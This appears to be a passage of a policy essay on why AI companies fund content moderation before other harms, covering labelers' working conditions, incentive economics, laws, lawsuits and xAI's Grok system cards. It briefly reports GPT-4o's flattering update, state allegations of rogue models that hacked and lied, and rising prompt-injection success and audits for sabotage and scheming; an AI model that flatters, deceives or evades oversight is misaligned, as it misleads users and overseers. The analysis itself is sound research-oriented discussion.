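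Waiting for governments may not help workers much. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who now runs RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will address the problem (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*, 2026). In July, more than 200 researchers and economists called on both governments and technology leaders to act (Reuters, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact*, 2026). They included 15 Nobel laureates and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

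The companies' own documents also undermine the claim that they can do little. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* calls the change "a force we can shape, not simply observe". In its research agenda, Anthropic treats the design of workplace AI systems as a factor in who benefits, and offers to fund experiments comparing designs workers helped develop with designs imposed from above. If design matters, the company making the product has some influence over the result.

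A deployer's responsibility depends on its position. A bank that replaces its call center with a chatbot chooses how many people to dismiss, how much notice to give and whether to retrain them. It can't reasonably pass those decisions to the government. A developer such as OpenAI has less control over any single job but sees more of the overall change. It can publish what it learns, warn customers and officials before a new capability arrives, pay for trials, and avoid lobbying against help for workers. These steps wouldn't prevent mass unemployment if AI became able to do most jobs, but they would still be a fair minimum. Most of them would take economists and money rather than the engineers who test for weapons risks.

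### The people who read disturbing material

The defense that governments should handle the problem is much weaker in the case of data workers, because the AI company buys their work and chooses the contractor, price, deadline and material.

A content filter begins with a written policy that defines, for example, a threat or sexual content involving a child. People mark which passages break the rules, and engineers train a classifier on their labels. People also label passages that weren't used in training, so that engineers can count what the classifier misses and what it blocks by mistake. After launch, people may check appeals, borderline cases and new slang, and their decisions can become training data for the next version.

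Making this process more efficient can make it worse for the readers. Suppose that one passage in 1,000 describes sexual violence and the engineers need 5,000 examples. People would have to read five million random passages to find them. If a crude filter first selects a set in which half the passages contain such descriptions, people need to read only 10,000. But someone who reads 200 passages a day would then see 100 descriptions of sexual violence a day instead of one every five days.

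The best-known case involved OpenAI and Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, starting in November 2021, to train a filter for ChatGPT. Some described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen people labeled the passages and took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70.

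All four workers whom TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They described the counseling as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said workers could ask for it at any time. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover supervisors, benefits and other costs, but a labeler took home at most 16 percent of what OpenAI paid. A company's spending on moderation contractors is therefore a poor guide to the workers' pay.

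Conditions have since varied by country and contractor. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that people in the United States who rated answers from Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic earned at least $16 an hour, far more than the Kenyan labelers had. Some had to review violent or sexual material they had not expected when they took the job. Google responded that its suppliers employ the raters. In Africa, the 2026 audit with the moderators' union found that moderators still lacked the conditions for decent work.

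Several groups of workers have gone to court. In September 2024, a Kenyan appeals court ruled that former Facebook moderators could sue Meta, even though Sama had employed them. More than 140 of the moderators had post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports from that December. In January 2025, contractors in California sued Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, alleging psychological harm from violent and suicidal material. The Kenyan diagnoses are serious evidence of suffering, but the people diagnosed were suing, and there was no comparison group to show how much of the suffering their work had caused. They had also reviewed images and videos, so their rate of illness may not apply to people who label text.

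### What supplier standards need to specify

Anthropic's statement that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay is typical of what companies publish about their suppliers. Guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, are more specific. They ask companies to pay above the local living wage, test a task on a small scale first and give workers a way to raise problems. A reader can compare a company's supplier code with a few practical points:

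- a minimum hourly wage after unpaid waiting and training time
- a daily limit on disturbing material, and the right to refuse it without losing pay
- counseling that the contractor can't monitor and that continues after the job ends
- coverage of subcontractors, with audits that include private interviews with workers

A code that covers all of these can still fail if the contract price is too low, because a contractor with a daily target and a tight budget will find it hard to let people stop reading. British law requires large companies to publish annual statements on modern slavery. These may describe audits of suppliers, but court records and union surveys are more likely to show what happened to individual workers.

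### When more moderation causes more harm

A company that responds to a scandal by doubling its content moderation may expose twice as many people to harmful material, while its safety budget will seem to have grown. If it adds no counseling or rest time, the existing protection for moderators has to cover twice the need. Part of the apparent gain in safety then comes from shifting harm from users to workers, who are often in poorer countries.

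Automation can break this link. Suppose a service handles 100 harmful posts an hour and people review 10 of them. If the volume doubles but better software lets people review only 3 percent of the posts, they see six an hour. Moderation has doubled while human exposure has fallen by 40 percent. But those six may be the most difficult or disturbing posts, and some reviewers will probably lose their jobs.

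Ending the work abruptly can hurt people too. Sama stopped working for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a related project to collect violent and sexual images. According to TIME, most of the labelers moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, and others lost their jobs. A company that wants to reduce this harm therefore has to pay for the workers' transition as well as for better filters. Managers should include that cost in the content moderation budget from the start, or moderation will look cheaper than it is when they compare it with other safety work.

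## Why content problems tend to be funded first

OpenAI was already paying people to label violent and sexual text in November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT. Weapons and cyberattacks became prominent in developers' documents later, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Content work therefore started earlier, though it fills only a small part of recent system cards. Managers had several reasons to begin there, and some of them now apply equally to hacking.

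### What managers can measure

A manager can see a bad output, save it and count how often it recurs. If a chatbot gives hateful answers to 30 of 1,000 test prompts in March and 10 in April, the team can report a measured improvement. A team that works on loss of control may have no comparable result to report after a year, because there probably wouldn't have been a catastrophe that year even without the team.

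A fault that is easy to notice can still take months to fix. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Within days, Google stopped the model from drawing people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature back within weeks, but it took about six months.

Economists have a more general explanation for why measurable work attracts effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A factory that pays workers per item has a similar problem if it can easily count the items but not judge their quality.

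In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer pays a fixed wage β, plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured result on the first task and α₂ on the second. The cost of effort, C, depends only on the total, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. If each hour produces one unit of result on average, the worker expects to gain

β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

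Moving one hour from the second task to the first changes the worker's payoff by α₁ − α₂. If the first bonus, α₁, is larger, the worker does best by spending every hour on the first task. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ has to be zero, and then even a tiny bonus for the first task leads the worker to spend no time on the second.

A noisy measure causes a milder form of the same problem. If a measure has random error with variance σ², a bonus of α makes the worker's pay uncertain, and the employer must pay a worker with risk aversion r an extra ½rα²σ² to accept that risk. The employer should therefore offer a smaller bonus when the measure is noisier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer should then also reduce the bonus on the task it can measure well, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract.

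Suppose ten people on a fixed salary split their time evenly between content and a risk that is hard to measure. With square-root returns, as in the two-harm model, the company gets a benefit of √5 + √5, or about 4.5. It then introduces a bonus for reducing bad outputs. The team now does the work of 14 people, but all of it on content, so the benefit falls to √14, or about 3.7. The team would have to do the work of 20 people to get the benefit back to 4.5.

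AI companies aren't known to publish bonus rules for their safety staff, so outsiders can't tell how closely the simple model fits. Promotions and quarterly targets could have the same effect as bonuses, and so could a chief executive who always asks about the same chart. But the model leaves out that many people who work on catastrophic risk care about it a great deal and wouldn't drop it for slightly more money.

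Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only in the first. An AI company could reward one team for lowering the rate of bad outputs and pay another a steady salary to look for unfamiliar dangers. This argument favors some separation between teams, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to stop separating "ethics" from "safety". An executive would also still have to divide the budget between the two teams, only one of which would have results that are easy to measure.

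OpenAI had a version of this problem in 2025, both in training a model and in evaluating it. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI said its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the test and trial results. Three days after the release, it began to withdraw the update. It thought one cause was a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that rewarded approval at the expense of honesty, which OpenAI mostly didn't measure.

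### Five proposed explanations

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five reasons why developers and academics attend to hate speech but neglect addiction and deskilling. Companies have to obey laws on discrimination and illegal content. They also want to sell their products, and people prefer products that they trust and that don't shock them. A reader can usually point to hateful or sexual text on the page, whereas dependence on a chatbot develops over months.

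Their fourth reason is that content offers easy wins. Researchers have labeled data and established methods for it, while testing for addiction might require following a person through many conversations. Their fifth is that industry has the computing power and pays the highest salaries, so academic research tends to follow industry's interests. In a footnote they admit that the list is incomplete and "heavily based on our perception". The five reasons are therefore hypotheses, and some fit the evidence better than others.

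In the early years, embarrassment is a more likely motive than compliance. The industry remembered Tay, the chatbot Microsoft had to withdraw within a day in 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages. Hate speech was on developers' agenda in 2022, before the main EU duties took effect in 2023 and 2024 and before Britain's first duties on illegal content, which date from March 2025 according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025).

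How tangible a harm is depends partly on how much a company spends to measure it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Emotional attachment is close to what Chalkidis and Søgaard call hard to identify, but OpenAI found a way to count it once it had a strong reason to, two months after a family sued over their son's death. The lack of a measure is therefore a weak excuse for neglecting a harm, at least for a company with money and access to the conversations.

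Industry's influence on academia may help explain why so few conference papers dealt with mental health, but it doesn't explain company budgets. The commercial motive better explains why companies would underfund work on addiction, since the obvious remedy is to get people to use the product less. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no economic incentive for companies to do that and want regulation instead.

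All five reasons explain the neglect of addiction better than they explain the attention to weapons. The same survey found that chemical attacks aided by a chatbot were on developers' agenda, even though such attacks would be rare, are hard to test for, and have little to do with how comfortable ordinary users feel.

### Which harms carry the largest penalties

Even if law can't explain why content work started early, it may explain why companies keep paying for it. These six laws are among the most important for AI companies:

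| Law | Main duties | Harm covered | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Reduce illegal content; protect children from harmful material | Content, some misuse | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Illegal content: March 2025; children: July 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Act on reports of illegal content; the largest services must also reduce systemic risks | Content, some misuse | 6% of worldwide turnover | Largest services: August 2023; others: February 2024 |
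| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models and respect copyright; test the most capable models and reduce systemic risks | Catastrophic risk, copyright | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Duties: August 2025; fines: August 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours | Content, misuse | About $53,000 per violation for platforms; prison for people who publish the images | Crimes: May 2025; removal: May 2026 |
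| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots must respond safely to suicidal users and protect minors | Content | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |

A company with revenue of €50 billion a year, all of it from services that these laws cover, could be fined up to €5 billion under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, €3 billion under the Digital Services Act and €1.5 billion under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The two largest fines are mainly for failures in handling content.

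But the British maximum can be much lower, because the regulator, Ofcom, counts only global revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025). If those parts brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, the maximum would be €500 million, a third of the AI Act's. The Digital Services Act's 6 percent applies to the company's whole turnover, so its maximum would still be €3 billion. So the largest of the three fines would still be mainly for failures over content.

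According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the British law exempts a chatbot that doesn't let users interact with each other, doesn't search multiple websites or databases for its answers and can't produce pornography. But the Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that chatbots are set to come under the rules on illegal content. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expects the government to make such changes through secondary legislation.

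The new British law also gives companies 48 hours to take down intimate images. People who fail to comply can face personal criminal liability, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). An executive may well fear prosecution more than a fine that shareholders pay.

California's penalty for breaking its rules on catastrophic risk is small by comparison. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $65 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The penalty is for failures such as not publishing a framework or not following it, so it doesn't measure what a catastrophe would cost the company in court.

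The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act doesn't show how large fines will be in practice. The first, in December 2025, was €120 million. X was fined for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data, not for failing to remove hateful or violent posts.

The quickest recent response to a content law came from the same company. In early January 2026, users were getting xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women, and in some cases children, that appeared on X. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, and within days X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The change came quickly even though xAI has only two or three safety staff, by the outside estimate. It isn't clear how much the possible fine contributed to the decision, because Indonesia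 and Malaysia had also just blocked Grok and politicians in several countries were furious.

None of the six laws in the table penalizes a company for eliminating jobs or for exposing data workers to disturbing text. Some other rules do protect workers. A different part of the EU AI Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, the highest rate in the Act. In the United States, larger employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or owe up to 60 days' back pay. But that rule applies to the employer, not the company that sold it the AI, and it doesn't cover an employer that only stops hiring junior staff.

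Data workers depend mostly on ordinary employment law for protection in the country where the contractor operates. The EU's directive on supply chains should eventually require the very largest companies to look for labor abuses at their suppliers, but lawmakers have delayed it until 2029 and narrowed it. For now, an AI company faces much more legal risk from a harmful image than from a contractor's unfair employment contract in Nairobi.

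### Lawsuits over minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of them. Other families also sued. Over the next year the company introduced a separate model for teenagers, notices about time spent on the service and reports for parents. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A ban like that drives away users, so it is better evidence of a change in priorities than another filter would be. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several of the families.

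In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Their complaint says that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never cut off the conversations. If so, OpenAI measured the problem and didn't act on it, which suggests that measurement isn't the whole explanation for why content problems tend to be funded first. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. It introduced parental controls the month after the suit and later added a system for estimating users' ages.

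On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in eight separate courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of Platformer's reporting. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Florida, British Columbia and dozens of private plaintiffs had already sued the company.

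The states are using consumer protection law, which punishes a company for misleading its customers. To win, a state usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, trace this approach to New Mexico's case against Meta. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state over teenagers and social media for $18 billion, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That is more than the three largest fines in the €50 billion example combined.

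These cases suit the courts because each has an identifiable child, a saved conversation and a date. A graduate whom nobody hired, or someone who gradually forgot how to write, has no comparable evidence. The families of people killed in an AI-assisted attack would have a case, but only after the attack. A company that budgets according to its legal exposure will therefore spend on protecting teenagers in conversations before it spends on AI's effects on jobs, whichever its managers think is more harmful.

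Besides their claims about content, the eight states accuse OpenAI of releasing rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users, and Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, a lawsuit best known for its claims about teenagers would force the company to do more work on loss of control, so public anger about one harm could increase funding for work on another.

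OpenAI introduced its main product response, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026, before the eight suits. It has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The Associated Press notes that the states' allegations may all date from before then. Lawsuits can evidently make a company build protections, but the states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

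OpenAI also asked the states for rules that "apply to the entire AI industry", and after its settlement Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has paid for age checks and lost some teenage users has an ordinary commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

### Customers, investors and recruits

A business that buys access to a model for its accountants wants to know who can read its data, whether an attacker could take over an agent, and who pays if the output infringes a copyright. It seldom worries that the model will use foul language. Between September 2023 and January 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to defend business customers against copyright claims, but there has been no similar series of promises to compensate customers for offensive answers.

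Startup founders who spoke to Dotan and colleagues during the public alarm about AI in September 2026 were thinking more about cybersecurity than about human extinction. One used frontier models to partly replace expensive security consultants. Dotan and colleagues expect cyber defense to become a major line of business for OpenAI and Anthropic, and say that the companies' safety-conscious and financially ambitious staff can agree on it. The sample was only a handful of founders, and people who run software companies naturally think about hackers. But their answers are a reason to doubt that customers always push developers toward content moderation.

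A chatbot company that depends on advertising will probably want more content moderation than one that relies on business contracts. IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising on X in November 2023 after an outcry over antisemitic posts. When OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said it would keep them away from conversations about subjects such as mental health and politics.

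Investors have punished a visible content failure at least once, when Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 percent on the Monday after Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. But they don't necessarily punish caution about graver risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the company said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the caution or may have concluded that a company willing to wait must be comfortably ahead.

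Researchers choosing between job offers also put pressure on companies, and they may care more about catastrophe than customers do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when a new recruit joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost every time, he says, a few such messages make those companies much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance. Even if the effect is somewhat exaggerated, it could matter when companies compete for a few hundred specialists.

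### Losses larger than the company

A content scandal can cost a company billions but seldom more than the company is worth, while a catastrophe could cost more than that. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they have invested, so they don't pay for damage beyond the point of bankruptcy. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

If a harm of size D has probability p, the expected loss to society is pD. The owners of a company worth V expect to lose at most p × min(D, V), because they can't lose more than V.

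Suppose a company worth $100 billion is certain to face $10 billion in lawsuits over content unless it does more moderation. It also has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion in both cases. The owners would pay up to $10 billion to prevent the lawsuits but only $1 billion to prevent the disaster, because the most they can lose is the company, and 1 percent of its value is $1 billion. They would undervalue preventing the disaster by a factor of ten even if the courts worked perfectly and every victim sued.

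The limit on liability takes effect at much smaller losses for small companies. Anthropic had a reported value of $965 billion in 2026, so its owners would bear almost all of the loss from the trillion-dollar disaster. A single wrongful-death verdict could bankrupt a startup worth $20 million, which leaves it no financial reason to prevent a second child's death. Limited liability therefore matters for catastrophic risk at large developers, but at small deployers it also matters for ordinary content harms.

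Victims of a disaster at Anthropic still couldn't expect to collect the company's full value of $965 billion, because much of it is investors' hope of future profits, which would vanish along with the company's reputation. Insurance could fill part of the gap, but Anthropic itself doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a company pays for the risk while it still has the money. This would work only if catastrophes usually come after smaller accidents that end up in court.

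Amodei and Mowshowitz, one of his more persistent critics, agree that lawsuits are not enough. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, and wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but says the incentives do not line up. The formula does leave out a helpful incentive, which is that executives and their families would also have to live through the disaster, and some executives plainly think about that.

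### Releases held back for graver risks

These incentives don't always favor content. Companies have recently delayed models because they could hack well, not because they produced rude content.

At the end of November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful uses. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that the pause had pushed back some launches. The pause is separate from the six-week delay in training. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

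In an earlier case the same year, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners in cyber defense could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the delay may have protected the public only briefly. OpenAI also slowed a model in August because of its cyber capabilities.

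Most of this comes from Amodei, who was answering critics and runs a newly listed company. But a delayed release is harder to fake than a commitment to safety, because outsiders can check whether a model is on sale.

Nolan reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. At least in this case, work on graver risks gained staff from model development, and there is no sign that any came from content moderation.

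The cyber delays fit fairly easily with the incentives that once favored content. A tester can count how many systems a model breaks into, Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, state prosecutors have included rogue agents in their complaints, and customers will pay for protection. Hacking has become visible and expensive, as hate speech was in 2022. Years of practice with content filters may also have made it easier for the companies to build misuse filters, in which case the early spending on content was partly an investment in later work.

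Spending on biological safeguards is harder to explain by bad publicity or customer demand, because no AI-assisted epidemic has embarrassed a company and strict filters annoy paying scientists. Amodei told his critics that biologists joke about Anthropic's safeguards and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. European rules on systemic risk give companies some incentive, as does the wish to attract researchers who worry about pandemics. It is also quite possible that the people in charge are afraid of a pandemic and are willing to lose some sales to avoid one.

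No developer is known to have held back a model because of its possible effect on jobs. Developers have the least incentive to address this risk, since a model that replaces more office work is easier to sell and breaks none of the six laws.

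## Testing whether content work displaced other work

A company can have good commercial reasons to deal with content problems first and still take nothing away from its work on other harms. For content moderation to crowd out work on weapons, for example, all of these have to be true:

- The company can't easily expand its safety budget.
- The people or tools that went to content could have done the weapons work.
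- They would have done it if content hadn't needed them.

If any of these is false, the company may still be neglecting weapons, but content moderation isn't the reason.

### How a safety budget runs out

Leading developers can raise plenty of money, but they may be less willing to make their products worse. Safety measures often make a product less useful, for example because a filter blocks harmless requests or a test delays a release. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will accept only a certain total loss of usefulness. Within that limit, the developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can invent measures that reduce usefulness less or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

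Suppose a developer will let safety measures make its product up to 10 percent less useful. Its content filter reduces usefulness by 3 points, its biology filter by 3, and its monitoring of AI agents by 4. After a scandal, it adopts a stricter content filter that reduces usefulness by 5 points. The total would now be 12, so the developer has to recover 2 points elsewhere, perhaps by monitoring fewer agents. Content moderation has then crowded out other safety work, even if the company could afford to hire anyone it wanted. But if the stricter filter attracts enough schools and advertisers to make up for the lost usefulness, the developer doesn't have to cut other safety work.

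Redwood Research thinks this model suits two situations. In one, the developer agrees with safety advocates but is in a hurry because a rival is close behind. In the other, the developer cares less about safety than the advocates do but will make concessions up to some overall limit, perhaps because valued employees might otherwise quit, and it lets the advocates choose the measures. The limit can rise if the developer's lead grows, because it then gains less from each further advance and should be willing to give up more for safety.

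The model of one shared safety budget fails when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, who have their own ideas about what matters, because the developer then does whatever will satisfy them. A company that changes its image generator because Ofcom is investigating hasn't necessarily become less willing to block questions about pathogens. Lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity seem to drive much of the spending on content, so the model probably describes that spending poorly.

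Content work could still displace other work even without any shortage. Redwood Research warns that a company's wish to appear safe can lead to "safety theater or efforts on unrelated problems". Politicians who are convinced by polite chatbots that a company is responsible may ask it fewer questions about weapons. This is plausible but hard to test, because testing it requires knowing what the politicians would otherwise have demanded.

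### Shared tools and scarce people

Some safety tools address several kinds of harm at once. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes input filters that check requests before the chatbot answers and reject those about bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI trains the filters on a mix of synthetic and real data, and uses Grok to attack them. Engineers who have built this process for one subject can probably extend it to another with much less effort than the first took.

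The filter missed 3 percent of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20 percent when the attacker added a prompt injection. xAI gives no comparable figures for self-harm or child abuse material.

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and that classifiers block the dangerous answers. Social media platforms had already been using classifiers on offensive posts for years.

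The overlap may extend to alignment. Willner (2024), in *Moderating AI and moderating with AI*, points out that developers steer their models with examples of good and bad answers, which people have to sort much as moderators sort posts. Willner wrote some of Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. He recalls that when 12 Facebook employees with a year's experience classified child abuse material independently, they agreed only about 40 percent of the time. A company that learns to judge content more consistently should also get better data for training models to refuse weapons requests. Willner's career in moderation may lead him to overestimate its relevance to other work, but the mechanism is straightforward.

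Account bans carry over too. A system that recognizes a banned user who returns with a new email address and the same bank card works equally well on a harasser, a fraudster and someone who keeps asking about nerve agents. Channels for reporting problems also carry over. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites people familiar with the matter who say that safety teams at X had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact about sexual images. A warning about a planned attack could have got lost in the same way.

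Other tools have only one use. Platforms find much child abuse material by matching uploads against a database of known images, which can't detect a newly edited photo or a recipe for a toxin. Many staff are specialized too. A moderator who knows Brazilian slang can't judge a laboratory protocol, and reviewing nudity would waste a virologist's skills. Content and weapons work are more likely to compete for engineers who train classifiers, investigators who trace accounts, and senior managers' attention.

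### What the staff would otherwise have done

Even an engineer who could do either job might have spent the time on something else. Some donors apply this reasoning to safety research. If a charity pays for a project that an AI company would have done itself a few months later, the charity adds very little, however good the project is.

Suppose a scandal leads a company to assign 30 engineers to content. Ten are new hires, 14 come from product teams and six come from weapons testing. The content work displaced at most six people's work on other safety problems, not 30. If the company had already planned to move four of those six to a new product, the number falls to two.

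xAI's record in 2025 allows a rough check from the opposite direction, because the company was loosening its content rules. Siddiqui and colleagues report that it rolled back restrictions on sexual material and released sexualized AI companions. If content moderation had been using up effort, this should have left more for graver harms. But the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had just two or three people for most of the year. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee says there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and that Elon Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

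xAI seems to have done little about either harmful content or catastrophic risks, in both cases because of its owner's attitude. This counts against the expectation that a company that cuts moderation will spend the savings on preventing catastrophe. However, the sources are mostly anonymous former staff, and one company isn't enough to establish a general rule.

### A before-and-after test

A scandal offers a better test if it suddenly forces one company to work harder on one harm. The tester measures effort on the other harms before and after, and compares the change with the change at a similar company that had no scandal. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In percentages, the estimate is

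(growth in other work at the company with the scandal) − (growth in other work at the comparison company)

Suppose the weapons team grows from 20 people to 24 at the company with the scandal, and from 50 to 75 at its rival. The growth rates are 20 and 50 percent, so the estimated effect of the scandal is −30 percentage points. At the rival's growth rate, the first company's team would have reached 30 people, so the scandal may have left it six people short of that, even though it grew.

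The result means little unless the scandal increased content work, the two teams would otherwise have grown at similar rates, and the scandal did not affect the comparison company. Even then, displacement is not the only possible explanation for a negative number, because a scandal can also drive away weapons specialists who no longer want to work at the company.

No company publishes the staff figures needed for this calculation. The next best option is to compare the tests that companies published before and after each shock, which can reveal a large cut in other safety work but not a small one.

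### The Grok scandal

The Grok scandal was sudden enough for the test. xAI built its image editing tools into X in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI published its card for Grok 4.1 in November, before the scandal, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, after it.

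| What xAI reported | November 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry tests | 7 | 6 |
| Hacking tests | 2 | 2 |
| Tests of honesty, flattery and overconfidence | 2 | 4 |
| Automated alignment audit | No | Yes |
| Testing by outsiders | No | Yes |
| Miss rates for the weapons filter | Yes | No |
| Tests of sexual images | No | No |

xAI dropped one biology test and stopped publishing the filter's miss rates, but it added a good deal on loss of control. The new audit looked for behavior such as sabotage. Outsiders tested the model's refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and checked it for deception and scheming. Biology had been a priority for some time, since xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) had called it the area of highest concern in August.

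This is only moderate evidence against a large reduction in work on more serious harms. Most of the weapons and hacking tests are public benchmarks that a handful of people could probably run, so the list of tests could stay much the same even if the team running them shrank.

Some of the results got worse. In a test of AI agents, Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode complied with 14 percent of the malicious tasks, and Grok 4.20 complied with 30 percent. The success rate of prompt injections rose from 5 to 33 percent. These figures measure how the model behaved, not how hard anyone worked on it, so they don't show whether the scandal distracted the safety staff. In its audit, xAI found that the new model was also more willing to follow an operator's harmful instructions, and called this a side effect of following instructions better in general.

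Legal requirements could instead explain the added tests. xAI dated its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which covers catastrophic risks, December 31, the day before California's SB 53 took effect. xAI must have written most of it before the scandal. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Without these laws, xAI might have cut its work on catastrophic risk after the scandal, and the cards are not enough to rule that out.

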